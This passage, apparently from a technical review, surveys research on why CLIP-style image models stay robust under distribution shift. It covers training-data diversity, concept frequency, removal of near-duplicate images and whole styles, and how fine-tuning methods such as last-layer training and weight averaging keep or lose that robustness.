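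They trained the same image network on these pictures, either with captions and a contrastive loss or with category labels alone. On most shifts, both kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. The best model trained on captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches. When the researchers replaced the captions with a template such as "a photo of a payphone", ImageNet accuracy rose to 50.5%, close to the ordinary classifier's 48.7%, but effective robustness did not improve.

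Half a million captions might be too few for language to help, so Fang and colleagues trained a new image network to match the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but again added no effective robustness.

The reverse experiment kept a varied set of images and removed most of the language. It used YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection on which CLIP-style models do show effective robustness. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches it to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. They then searched the captions for ImageNet category names, kept the 1.7 million images whose text matched exactly one category, and fine-tuned the network on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. On the shifted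 test sets, the two models averaged 18.8% and 19.9%, and their effective robustness was similar. The network still depended on language for its labels, but these came from a simple word search of the captions instead of a language model.

Prompts and the contrastive loss also did not explain the gain in robustness. Across more than a hundred combinations of prompts and category names, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are equally inaccurate on every test and so narrow the gap between tests. Models trained with other contrastive methods on ImageNet images alone showed little or no effective robustness.

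Fang and colleagues concluded that the remaining candidate, the training distribution, was almost the only cause of the robustness. They argue that captions help indirectly, by letting developers gather varied images without having to label them consistently.

The experiments are strong evidence against the other explanations, at least at this scale. They show less about what makes a distribution good. Fang and colleagues called the better distribution "more diverse", but they compared two datasets that differ in many ways and did not vary diversity alone. They also used ImageNet as the reference, so Shi and colleagues' objection to that choice applies to the YFCC result.

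### Mixing web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining several web sources produces a more robust model than any one of them, as it should if diversity in the ordinary sense were enough. They used six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two broader collections of web pages, one of them LAION. They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each.

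No source produced the most robust models on every test. Shutterstock did best on sketches and Reddit on ObjectNet's everyday objects, while on ImageNetV2 the models from all six sources fell on the same line. Whether a dataset seems to produce robust or fragile models can therefore depend on which shift a researcher tests.

The researchers then trained on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. The mixture's line fell between the lines for the two sources. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's, and using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the half-and-half mixture of 15 million. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect, so developers can predict how a mixture will behave without training a model on it.

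Nguyen and colleagues also derived this pattern in a simplified setting. Suppose a classifier must separate two classes of points, and let θ be the direction in which the classes differ in the training data. In the reference test they differ along θ₁, and in the shifted test along θ₂. For large datasets, accuracy on test i approaches

accᵢ = Φ(cos(θᵢ, θ) · ρᵢ · k),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρᵢ measures how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in that test, and k combines the amount of training data, its noise and the training algorithm. The factor k is the same for both tests. Undoing Φ on each side and dividing one equation by the other removes it:

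Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) / Φ⁻¹(acc_reference) = cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁).

The right-hand side is the slope of the line. It depends on the direction of the training data but not on the number of examples or the learning algorithm, which agrees with the experiments on dataset size.

Mixing two training sources can produce a model whose robustness falls between those of models trained on each source alone. Suppose that both tests are equally noisy and that their directions are 60° apart. A source aligned with the reference test has a slope of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5, and a source halfway between the tests has a slope of cos 30° / cos 30° = 1. An equal mixture points 15° away from the reference direction, so its slope is cos 45° / cos 15° ≈ 0.73. At 84% accuracy on the reference test, models trained on the first source, the second source and the mixture would score about 69%, 84% and 77% on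 the shifted test.

The theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes, so it shows how dilution could arise but not that it arises this way in CLIP. Dilution concerns effective robustness, and a larger dataset can still raise accuracy on every test. But Nguyen and colleagues showed that adding variety to the training data does not protect against every shift. Whether new data help depends on how they relate to the conditions in which the model will be used.

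### How often a concept appears

A single dataset can also cover some concepts more than others. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five pretraining datasets and compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. The concepts came from 27 test datasets and included objects, scenes and activities. The researchers searched for each concept in the captions, and in the images with an automatic tagger, then counted the image-caption pairs in which both searches found it.

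Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples).

Each tenfold increase in examples brings the same gain. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a bird raised accuracy by 10 points, the next 10 points would take another 90,000 pictures. The pattern held for recognising, retrieving and generating images.

Common concepts also have more training images that closely resemble the test images, which could produce the same trend. The researchers repeated the analysis on a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell substantially, but frequency still predicted it. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs, in which concepts were distributed differently than on the web.

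This evidence is mostly correlational. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, as a wormsnake is harder to tell from other snakes than a dog is to recognise. The artificial data reduce this concern but don't remove it, because the comparison is still between different concepts rather than between rare and common versions of the same one.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets, and the same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset. A second web crawl is therefore likely to have many of the same gaps as the first. When Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap seemed to be narrowing among larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

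*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP copes better with uneven data than ordinary classifiers trained on labels. A category's frequency predicted accuracy less strongly for CLIP. Part of the reason is the loss, which makes an ordinary classifier choose among all its categories at every step, so rare ones always compete with all the common ones. CLIP only has to distinguish the captions in the current batch. When the researchers gave an ordinary classifier a small random selection of categories at each step, its bias towards common categories fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions.

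More descriptive captions reduced the bias further and raised accuracy. Wen and colleagues used "robustness" to mean resistance to imbalance in the training data, so their result doesn't contradict the experiments on ImageNet-Captions. It suggests that captions and the contrastive loss help with rare concepts, even if they help little when the style of the images changes.

### Removing images close to the tests

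The simplest explanation for CLIP's success on sketches is that it trained on nearly identical sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such images in LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million images. They used a CLIP model to measure how similar two pictures were in content and style. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates but only 35% of those without a close counterpart.

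To test whether similarity caused the high scores, the researchers removed the similar images and trained again. They started with about 200 million LAION images, with duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture. The remaining training data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

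This removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would be expected to score roughly 14%, so about 30 points of effective robustness remained. When the researchers removed images close to any of six test sets, accuracy on sketches was still 44.1%, and accuracy on artistic renditions fell only from 72.9% to 67.9%.

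Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches were a factor but not the main one, and that CLIP learns features that generalise better because its training data is large and diverse. If so, web-scale pretraining would both make more inputs familiar to a model and help it with inputs that its training data did not contain.

But the procedure removed only particular sketches, so the training data still contained others. A model could recognise a sketched dog by combining what it had learned about dogs from photographs with what it had learned about drawing from sketches of cats. The researchers pointed this out and left open whether it explained the result. They did not try to remove all sketches, partly because it was unclear whether to count cases such as a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

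### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes copies of test images in the training data from domain contamination, where training and test images share only a style. It classifies images by texture. Photographs and realistic computer images, which preserve fine texture, are natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture are renditions. Images that mix the two are ambiguous.

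The researchers labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 images from the usual test sets by hand, then trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set a threshold strict enough that, in a validation set, 98% of the images assigned to a domain belonged to it. This produced sets of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because in several of them at least 5% of the images came from the wrong domain.

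The classifiers also found renditions in the data from the earlier experiment. After images close to the six test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were renditions. The earlier result therefore shows that CLIP doesn't need close copies of the test sketches, but not that it would recognise sketches without having trained on drawings.

The researchers then trained CLIP models on equally large sets of 57 million images, with these results on the cleaned tests:

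| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but did slightly better on the cleaned photograph tests. On the original, uncleaned photograph tests, it did slightly worse than the model trained on random web images (36.9% versus 37.6%). The loss on renditions therefore doesn't indicate a generally weaker model.

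The random web sample also contains many ambiguous images, so it differs from the photographs in more than its share of renditions. The second row is a cleaner comparison. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Across dataset sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, photograph-only models consistently reached only about 0.4 times the accuracy of web-trained models on most rendition tests.

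Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". For renditions, the evidence supports most of this claim. Some knowledge does carry over from photographs, since 17.8% is well above guessing on tests with hundreds of categories. But that figure may overstate how much, because at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million images could be misclassified, and some of those may be drawings.

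The claim is less convincing for shifts between kinds of photograph. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the photograph-only models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered web data. Removing renditions from the training data took away the advantage on renditions but not on unusual photographs.

### Better features or fewer unseen domains

Training on diverse data could help in two ways. It might teach a model better features, such as the shape of a dog independent of fur, lighting and drawing style, which would work even in styles the model had never encountered. Or it might just expose the model to more styles. Wider coverage weakens only premise 3 of the argument for brittleness, that use takes a system outside its training conditions, while better features would also weaken premise 4, that nothing in training corrects what it does there.

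The drop from 39.6% to 17.8% favours the coverage reading, because features that worked in any style should still work after one style is removed from the training data. The results on concept frequency also favour it, as does the finding that mixed web sources give intermediate robustness, since a source rich in drawings loses some of its advantage on sketches when it is mixed with other images.

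However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. If a model had to learn each style separately, extra photographs would not reduce the number of drawings it needed. Photographs evidently teach something useful about drawings, although a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of additional photographs. (The paper's text puts the best ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. An equal split fits both.)

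Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated these possibilities more finely. They began with captioned photographs and added controlled amounts of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" images, which are very rough doodles. They kept the total amount of data comparable and tested every model on the same sketches:

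| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of unrelated objects | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches including the tested kinds of object | 44.3% |

Accuracy rises by 24.8 points from the first row to the last. Other styles alone provided 10.6 of those points, or 43%, so diversity improved recognition of a style that was missing from training. Adding sketches of unrelated objects brought the total to 70% of the gain. In that case, the training data included both the style and the test objects, but never together. Researchers call handling such new combinations compositional generalisation.

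Kempf and colleagues used this result to reinterpret the 2023 experiment. They suggested that deleting the sketches closest to the test images left many others, so the model could still recombine what it had learned. That would explain why accuracy fell only slightly in that experiment but collapsed when the whole style was removed. They called this explanation plausible and said further analysis was needed to rule out other explanations.

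Recombination was also easy to disrupt. When the training data included all the other styles plus sketches of some, but not all, of the categories offered as answers in the test, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to treat any sketch as one of the categories it had seen sketched. To test this, they used sketches of categories that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. A partial sample of a new domain can thus teach a misleading shortcut, even when the rest of the training data are diverse.

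The models failed more clearly on doodles. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles in categories it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% in categories it had seen in several other styles and never as doodles. The researchers removed style names from the captions in case these encouraged the model to treat doodles separately. This brought its final representations of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the categories it hadn't seen as doodles was only 0.7%. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with other styles. Kempf and colleagues inferred that a model generalises only when it processes different styles in sufficiently similar ways, although the comparison doesn't establish whether similar processing causes generalisation or the reverse.

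They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. These also improved as the data became more diverse, but they stayed below CLIP, possibly because captions carry more information than labels. The gap somewhat weakens the earlier conclusion that language contributes almost nothing.

So coverage accounts for most of the gain on drawings, and better features account for a smaller part, which depends on how closely the new style resembles familiar ones. Sketches have much in common with clip art and paintings, but doodles apparently have too little for the features to help much. These experiments can't separate the two explanations for unusual photographs, because they did not remove particular viewpoints or settings from the training data. Training on web photographs may produce better features, or it may just cover more unusual views, such as chairs seen from behind.

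### From CLIP to language models

All of these experiments used image models, and most used far less data than OpenAI's CLIP. Kempf and colleagues' base datasets ranged from about half a million to 10 million images, and the largest set in the style-removal experiment had 57 million, compared with CLIP's 400 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected their result to hold for larger datasets because it barely changed as their own grew fourteenfold. That extrapolation is reasonable for models of the same kind, but it is less certain for much bigger models, because larger models improve faster on rare concepts.

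The finding about concept frequency has the closest parallel in research on language models. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked language models' performance at question answering and numerical reasoning to how often the relevant material appeared in the pretraining data. They also cite work showing that large text datasets, like image datasets, contain many rare items. A language model is therefore probably less reliable on obscure subjects than on common ones.

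The evidence on styles is harder to extend to language models. A comparable experiment would remove all writing of one kind, such as legal documents or dialogue, and retrain a large language model from scratch. This would be expensive and would require a clear boundary between that kind of writing and the rest. Even for images, the strict classifiers left 64% of the web sample in the ambiguous group. Text is probably harder to separate, since novels contain letters, news reports quote contracts and programmers explain their code in ordinary prose.

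The older comparison of GloVe-based models with BERT fits the view that the kind of training matters more than its quantity alone, but it can't isolate the effect of the training data as the image experiments did.

Much of what is new to a deployed language model is also likely to be an unfamiliar combination of familiar things, such as a known kind of contract applied to an unusual business. For these cases, the experiment with sketches of unrelated objects may be a better guide than the one that removed a style completely. In the sketch experiment, diverse training raised accuracy from 19.5% to 36.9%, but sketches that encouraged the wrong shortcut reduced that gain by about half.

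## What fine-tuning on a narrow task keeps and what it loses

Most of the CLIP results so far come from zero-shot use. A developer who needs a model for one job, such as classifying satellite images, usually fine-tunes it on labelled examples, which improves its accuracy at that job. Fine-tuning also gives the model a second fixed objective, defined on far less varied data than the pretraining objective.

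Radford and colleagues noticed that adapting CLIP to ImageNet made it less accurate on some other kinds of images. They trained a new final layer on ImageNet's labels and left the rest of the network unchanged. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists the results. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 75.9% on ImageNetV2, but fell from 88.9% to 84.2% on artistic renditions and from 60.2% to 57.4% on sketches.

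CLIP lost effective robustness on ImageNetV2 even though its accuracy there improved. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a line relating ordinary models' ImageNetV2 accuracy to their ImageNet accuracy, with a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.49 on the logit scale. On that line, a model with CLIP's original ImageNet accuracy would score about 64% on ImageNetV2, and one with its new accuracy about 76%. CLIP was therefore about 6 points above the line before this training and on the line after it. On renditions, CLIP was still far ahead of ResNet-101 afterwards.

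So the training removed CLIP's advantage on photographs much like ImageNet's but left much of its advantage on drawings.

### What the starting point can change

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers an explanation based on logistic regression, a very simple classifier. The classifier gives each input x a score w · x, where w is a list of weights, and converts the score into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−w · x)) that the label is positive. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. In this setting, pretraining means starting from weights learned elsewhere.

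The theorem makes two assumptions. All the training inputs lie in a subspace, such as a flat plane inside a three-dimensional space, and the loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, gradient descent then ends at

w = w*_ref + (the part of the initial weights orthogonal to the subspace).

The term w*_ref depends only on the training data. The initial weights survive only in directions that the training data never enter.

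The proof uses the fact that in gradient descent, each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input. Every update therefore lies in the subspace, and the part of the weights orthogonal to it doesn't change. Within the subspace, the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that gradient descent reaches from any start.

Suppose there are four training examples, all at the point (1, 0), and three are positive and one negative. The score at this point is just the first weight, w₁. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share of positives:

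1 / (1 + e^(−w₁)) = 3/4, so w₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Every starting point leads to this value. The second weight, w₂, multiplies zero in every example, as the lava weight did for the engineer's robot, so it never changes. Say it is 0 in a model trained from scratch and 2 in a pretrained one. The two models then give these scores:

| Input | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
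| (−2, 0) | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.55 | 1.45 |

The models give the same answer on the first two inputs, although neither was trained on (−2, 0). On the third, the model trained from scratch gives a 37% probability of a positive label and the pretrained model gives 81%. Pretraining determined the pretrained model's answer, and whether that answer is right depends on whether 2 was a good value for the second weight.

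Suppose that after deployment, three out of four inputs at (1, 0) are negative. Both models still predict positive for these inputs, so they are right only a quarter of the time. A better value for w₂ would not help, and fine-tuning has overwritten whatever pretraining had put in w₁.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesized from this result that pretraining should help real networks only with out-of-support shifts. These shifts bring inputs that the original data could not reasonably have contained, such as night-time photographs for a model trained on daytime ones. In an in-support shift, the original data could reasonably have contained every input, and only the frequencies change. For example, a training set might show 90% of its cats indoors and 90% of its dogs outdoors, while the test set reverses these shares.

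To test this, they made four altered versions of ImageNet. Two had in-support shifts:

- In the spurious tint shift, half the training images had a colour tint specific to their category and the rest had a random tint. All the test images had random tints.
- In the label shift, half the categories supplied 20% of the training images but 80% of the test images.

The other two versions used out-of-support shifts. The training images were normal, and the test images were randomly tinted in one version and upside down in the other. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained image networks on each training set and compared them with a network trained from scratch. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to unseen tints and upside-down images, but almost none to spurious tints or changed category frequencies.

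Varying the strength of the bias made little difference, except that the pretrained networks did gain some robustness when 90% of the training images had their category's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and that the pretrained networks generalised better from the few examples.

They also compared 55 pretrained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on it from scratch. The highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 percentage points, even though the largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Some of the same models had much higher effective robustness on sketches.

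The sketches and renditions also include a few images that look much like ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate how likely each image was to have come from ImageNet, and found that pretrained models gained much more on the images that looked unlike ImageNet, even after adjusting for difficulty. But the classifier judged only 162 of about 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions to be ImageNet-like, so the comparison depends on a small and unusual set of images.

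ImageNetV2 fits the hypothesis less well. The classifier put 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images in the unfamiliar group, yet pretrained models gained very little on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think these photographs may be harder rather than new in kind. That is plausible, but it means a classifier's ability to tell two datasets apart is not enough to predict whether pretraining will help.

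### Replacing a biased dataset

If pretraining doesn't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data, developers have to correct it some other way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with models trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can lower its loss by using gender as a clue. The researchers therefore measured accuracy separately for blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men, and judged each model by its accuracy on the worst group.

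A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. The researchers then made a replacement dataset that paired each photograph with a copy in which only the hair was changed to the other class. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on just 64 of these images gave high overall accuracy, and accuracy on the worst group was much better than with all of CelebA.

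All 64 images showed women, but the model also had to classify men. A network trained from scratch on the edited photographs also became more robust, but it needed many more images to reach similar accuracy and generalised less well from women to men. Editing the photographs removed the reward for using gender, while pretraining supplied the knowledge of faces that the small dataset lacked.

A second experiment used satellite images, from 2002–2012 for training and 2016–2017 for testing. The researchers measured accuracy in the region where each model did worst. Pretraining improved this accuracy, as did retraining the last layer on data that gave every region equal weight. Doing both improved it most. The two remedies mostly corrected errors on different images, as one would expect if pretraining helped with the later years and rebalancing helped with underrepresented regions.

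### Robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues took networks pretrained on Google's collection of 300 million labelled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose at first and then declined. By the end of training it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and artistic renditions. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount.

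During the decline, the models' accuracy was still rising on both ImageNet and the shifted images. It rose faster on ImageNet, until the models did no better on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

At its peak robustness, a model also made different mistakes from ordinary models. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every ordinary model in the comparison, and the most accurate of the highly robust models got 10% of these right. The researchers looked through the 237 images it got right and found no pattern.

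Their attempts to keep the robustness failed. One was to mix pretraining data into fine-tuning so that the network would stay accurate on its original task. Fine-tuning a small ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 normally cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing in pretraining data preserved most of that accuracy, at 63%, but the network still lost its effective robustness.

The one-layer theorem may explain the decline if one of its assumptions is dropped. Suppose all four training examples at (1, 0) are positive. The loss then has no minimum, because increasing w₁ always lowers it. The second weight still stays at 2, but the score at (−0.5, 1) is 2 − 0.5w₁, which becomes negative once w₁ passes 4. Further training has outweighed the pretrained knowledge without erasing it. Large networks can often fit every label in their training data, so this case may describe them better than the original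 one. This explanation of what Andreassen and colleagues saw is untested.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

A network with more than one layer can also lose pretrained knowledge in a way that the theorem rules out. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a two-layer linear network. The first layer turns an input into features, and the second turns them into an answer.

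For example, suppose the correct answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight v. Pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is a perfect feature because v = 2 would then give the correct answer for every input. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0), whose correct answer is 2.

If the developer trains only the last layer, v becomes 2 and the network is right everywhere. If the developer trains both layers and v starts at 0, then v and b₁ change together until v × b₁ = 2. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. b₂ stays at 1 because the second coordinate is 0 in every training input. The network then correctly outputs 2 for (1, 0) but outputs about 1.25 for (0, 1), where the correct answer is also 2.

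The feature for the unseen direction is intact, but the last layer has adapted to a stretched version of the feature for the seen direction. In the one-layer theorem, fine-tuning cannot change a model's answers in directions absent from the data, but here the product v × b₂, which corresponds to w₂, moved from 0 to 1.25.

This suggests training the last layer first and the whole network afterwards. In the example, v is already 2 when the second stage begins, so nothing needs to change. Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten distribution shifts, including satellite images from other continents and several of the usual ImageNet variants:

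| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Training the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training the last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Training the last layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On eight of the ten shifts, training only the last layer did better than training the whole model. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and a similar copy of CIFAR-10, both built to resemble the original data closely. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for last-layer training.

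The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the theory, fine-tuning moves features only along directions in the training data. In one of the real datasets, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images farther than those of shifted images, as predicted, but the difference was small (an average distance of 0.0188 versus 0.0167). Training the last layer first reduced both movements nearly twentyfold, which fits the theory better.

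*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) later found the opposite ranking in a comparison of seven fine-tuning methods across six training domains. Training only the last layer gave the lowest average robustness to shifted data, 61%, and training the whole network gave the highest, 73%. Kumar and colleagues had limited their claim to good pretrained features and large shifts, and had also found that full fine-tuning could be more robust when the pretrained model was weaker. Developers therefore can't rely on freezing the pretrained layers to keep a model robust.

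### Averaging with the original model

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune a model in the usual way and then average its weights with those of the zero-shot model:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned.

With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally gives useless results, but these two share a starting point, and accuracy stays high at every point between them. On the five shifted ImageNet sets, averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy also improved. On six other shifts, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on the original data by at most 0.3 points.

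The theorem's guarantee about in-support shifts also does not cover averaging, because averaging moves every weight back towards its pretrained value, including weights that the fine-tuning data had determined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore expect averaging to help even when the fine-tuning data are biased, since the zero-shot model was never trained on those data. In effect, the developer gives up some optimisation of the new objective.

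Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could greatly change robustness, and that accuracy on the target data did not indicate which settings were best. A developer who checks only familiar data therefore can't tell a robust fine-tuned model from a fragile one, which is an ordinary engineering example of premise 2 of the argument for brittleness.

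More recent methods have reduced the loss further. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) compared several of them on a smaller CLIP model. Their own method lets fine-tuning move the model's internal representations of images and captions, but penalises differences in how they move. This preserves their relative positions, which partly encode which things are alike.

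| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.7% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.9% | 66.1% |
| Last layer first | 81.7% | 60.3% | 73.5% |
| Suzuki and colleagues' method | 82.5% | 63.2% | 77.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points but lowered it on renditions by almost 12. The new method kept nearly all of the original accuracy on renditions, so adapting a model doesn't have to cause this loss. However, the method needs a second set of varied captioned images during fine-tuning. According to *StarFT* (2025), it is still unclear which parts of a zero-shot model's knowledge make it robust and how fine-tuning could preserve them.

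### Better methods or stronger pretraining

Domain generalisation researchers train a model on several kinds of image, such as sketches and product photographs, and test it on a kind they held back. Scores on their benchmarks have risen sharply, but many recent methods also start from the pretrained model CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much of the improvement came from the training methods.

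Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the pretrained model matched each test image with the text of its correct label. They removed images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the name of the object in writing. The rest they divided into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. All the methods below started from the same pretrained model, and the figures are averages over five datasets:

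| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Last layer first | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| CLIPood, a recent method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model 8 points worse on images it already handled well and did not improve it on the others. CLIPood did better, partly because it averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, much as Wortsman and colleagues do. A combination of two older methods matched CLIPood on the poorly aligned images, with 57.2%.

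Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features and largely fail to learn new ones that generalise. Their results support a weaker claim. Fine-tuning with CLIPood improved on the pretrained model by 9 points on poorly aligned images and by nearly 6 points on well-aligned ones, so it did help where pretraining was weak. However, it closed only about a third of the gap to a model trained on the test domain for poorly aligned images, compared with almost half for well-aligned ones.

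One dataset, of wildlife camera photographs, also accounts for much of the remaining gap. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scored 19.9%, while a model trained on the test domain scored 83.2%. Without this dataset, the average gap on poorly aligned images shrinks from about 19 points to about 8. Poorly aligned images are also harder for every method, including the one trained on their domain.

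The researchers call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the split depends on what the model had learned, not on what its training data contained. A test image's similarity to the closest image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. The match between image and label predicted it much better. A web-scale dataset can contain a kind of picture without teaching the model to recognise what is in it, for instance when the labelled object takes up a small part of the scene.

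### What this means for fixed objectives

A fixed objective and its training data determine only some of a model's behaviour. Pretraining can fill in the rest, such as the weight the robot gives to lava, but it does not correct behaviour that the objective or data wrongly reward. Filling these gaps answers part of premise 4, the claim that nothing in training corrects the divergence outside familiar conditions.

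Premise 1 still holds. A model could score better on CelebA's labels by using gender as a clue to hair colour, and CLIP's pretraining didn't stop the fine-tuned model from doing so. Similarly, a pretrained agent in CoastRunners might take longer to find the lagoon, or never find it if training ended early, but circling there would still earn the highest score.

Pretraining can also give a network unhelpful responses to things its fine-tuning data doesn't cover. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 that was strongly affected by tennis balls in a picture. Tennis balls are a category in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, and they had little effect on a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

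It is uncertain how far the rule extends to large networks, because the theorem concerns the span of the training data, while the experiments concern its support. In logistic regression, a few examples can determine a model's answer for every input in the subspace they span, including inputs nothing like them. A deep network can fit the same training images in many ways that give different answers even on new images of a familiar kind, so its starting point could matter there too. In experiments, pretraining gave image models almost no benefit under in-support shifts. The theorem suggests this result but does not prove it for such networks.

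Language models already seem to follow the rule less strictly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work by Tu and colleagues, who found that pretrained language models can do better than other models when a misleading pattern in the fine-tuning data stops holding, because they learn more from the few training examples that contradict it. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task also sometimes changes its behavior on unrelated tasks, which the one-layer theorem doesn't allow.

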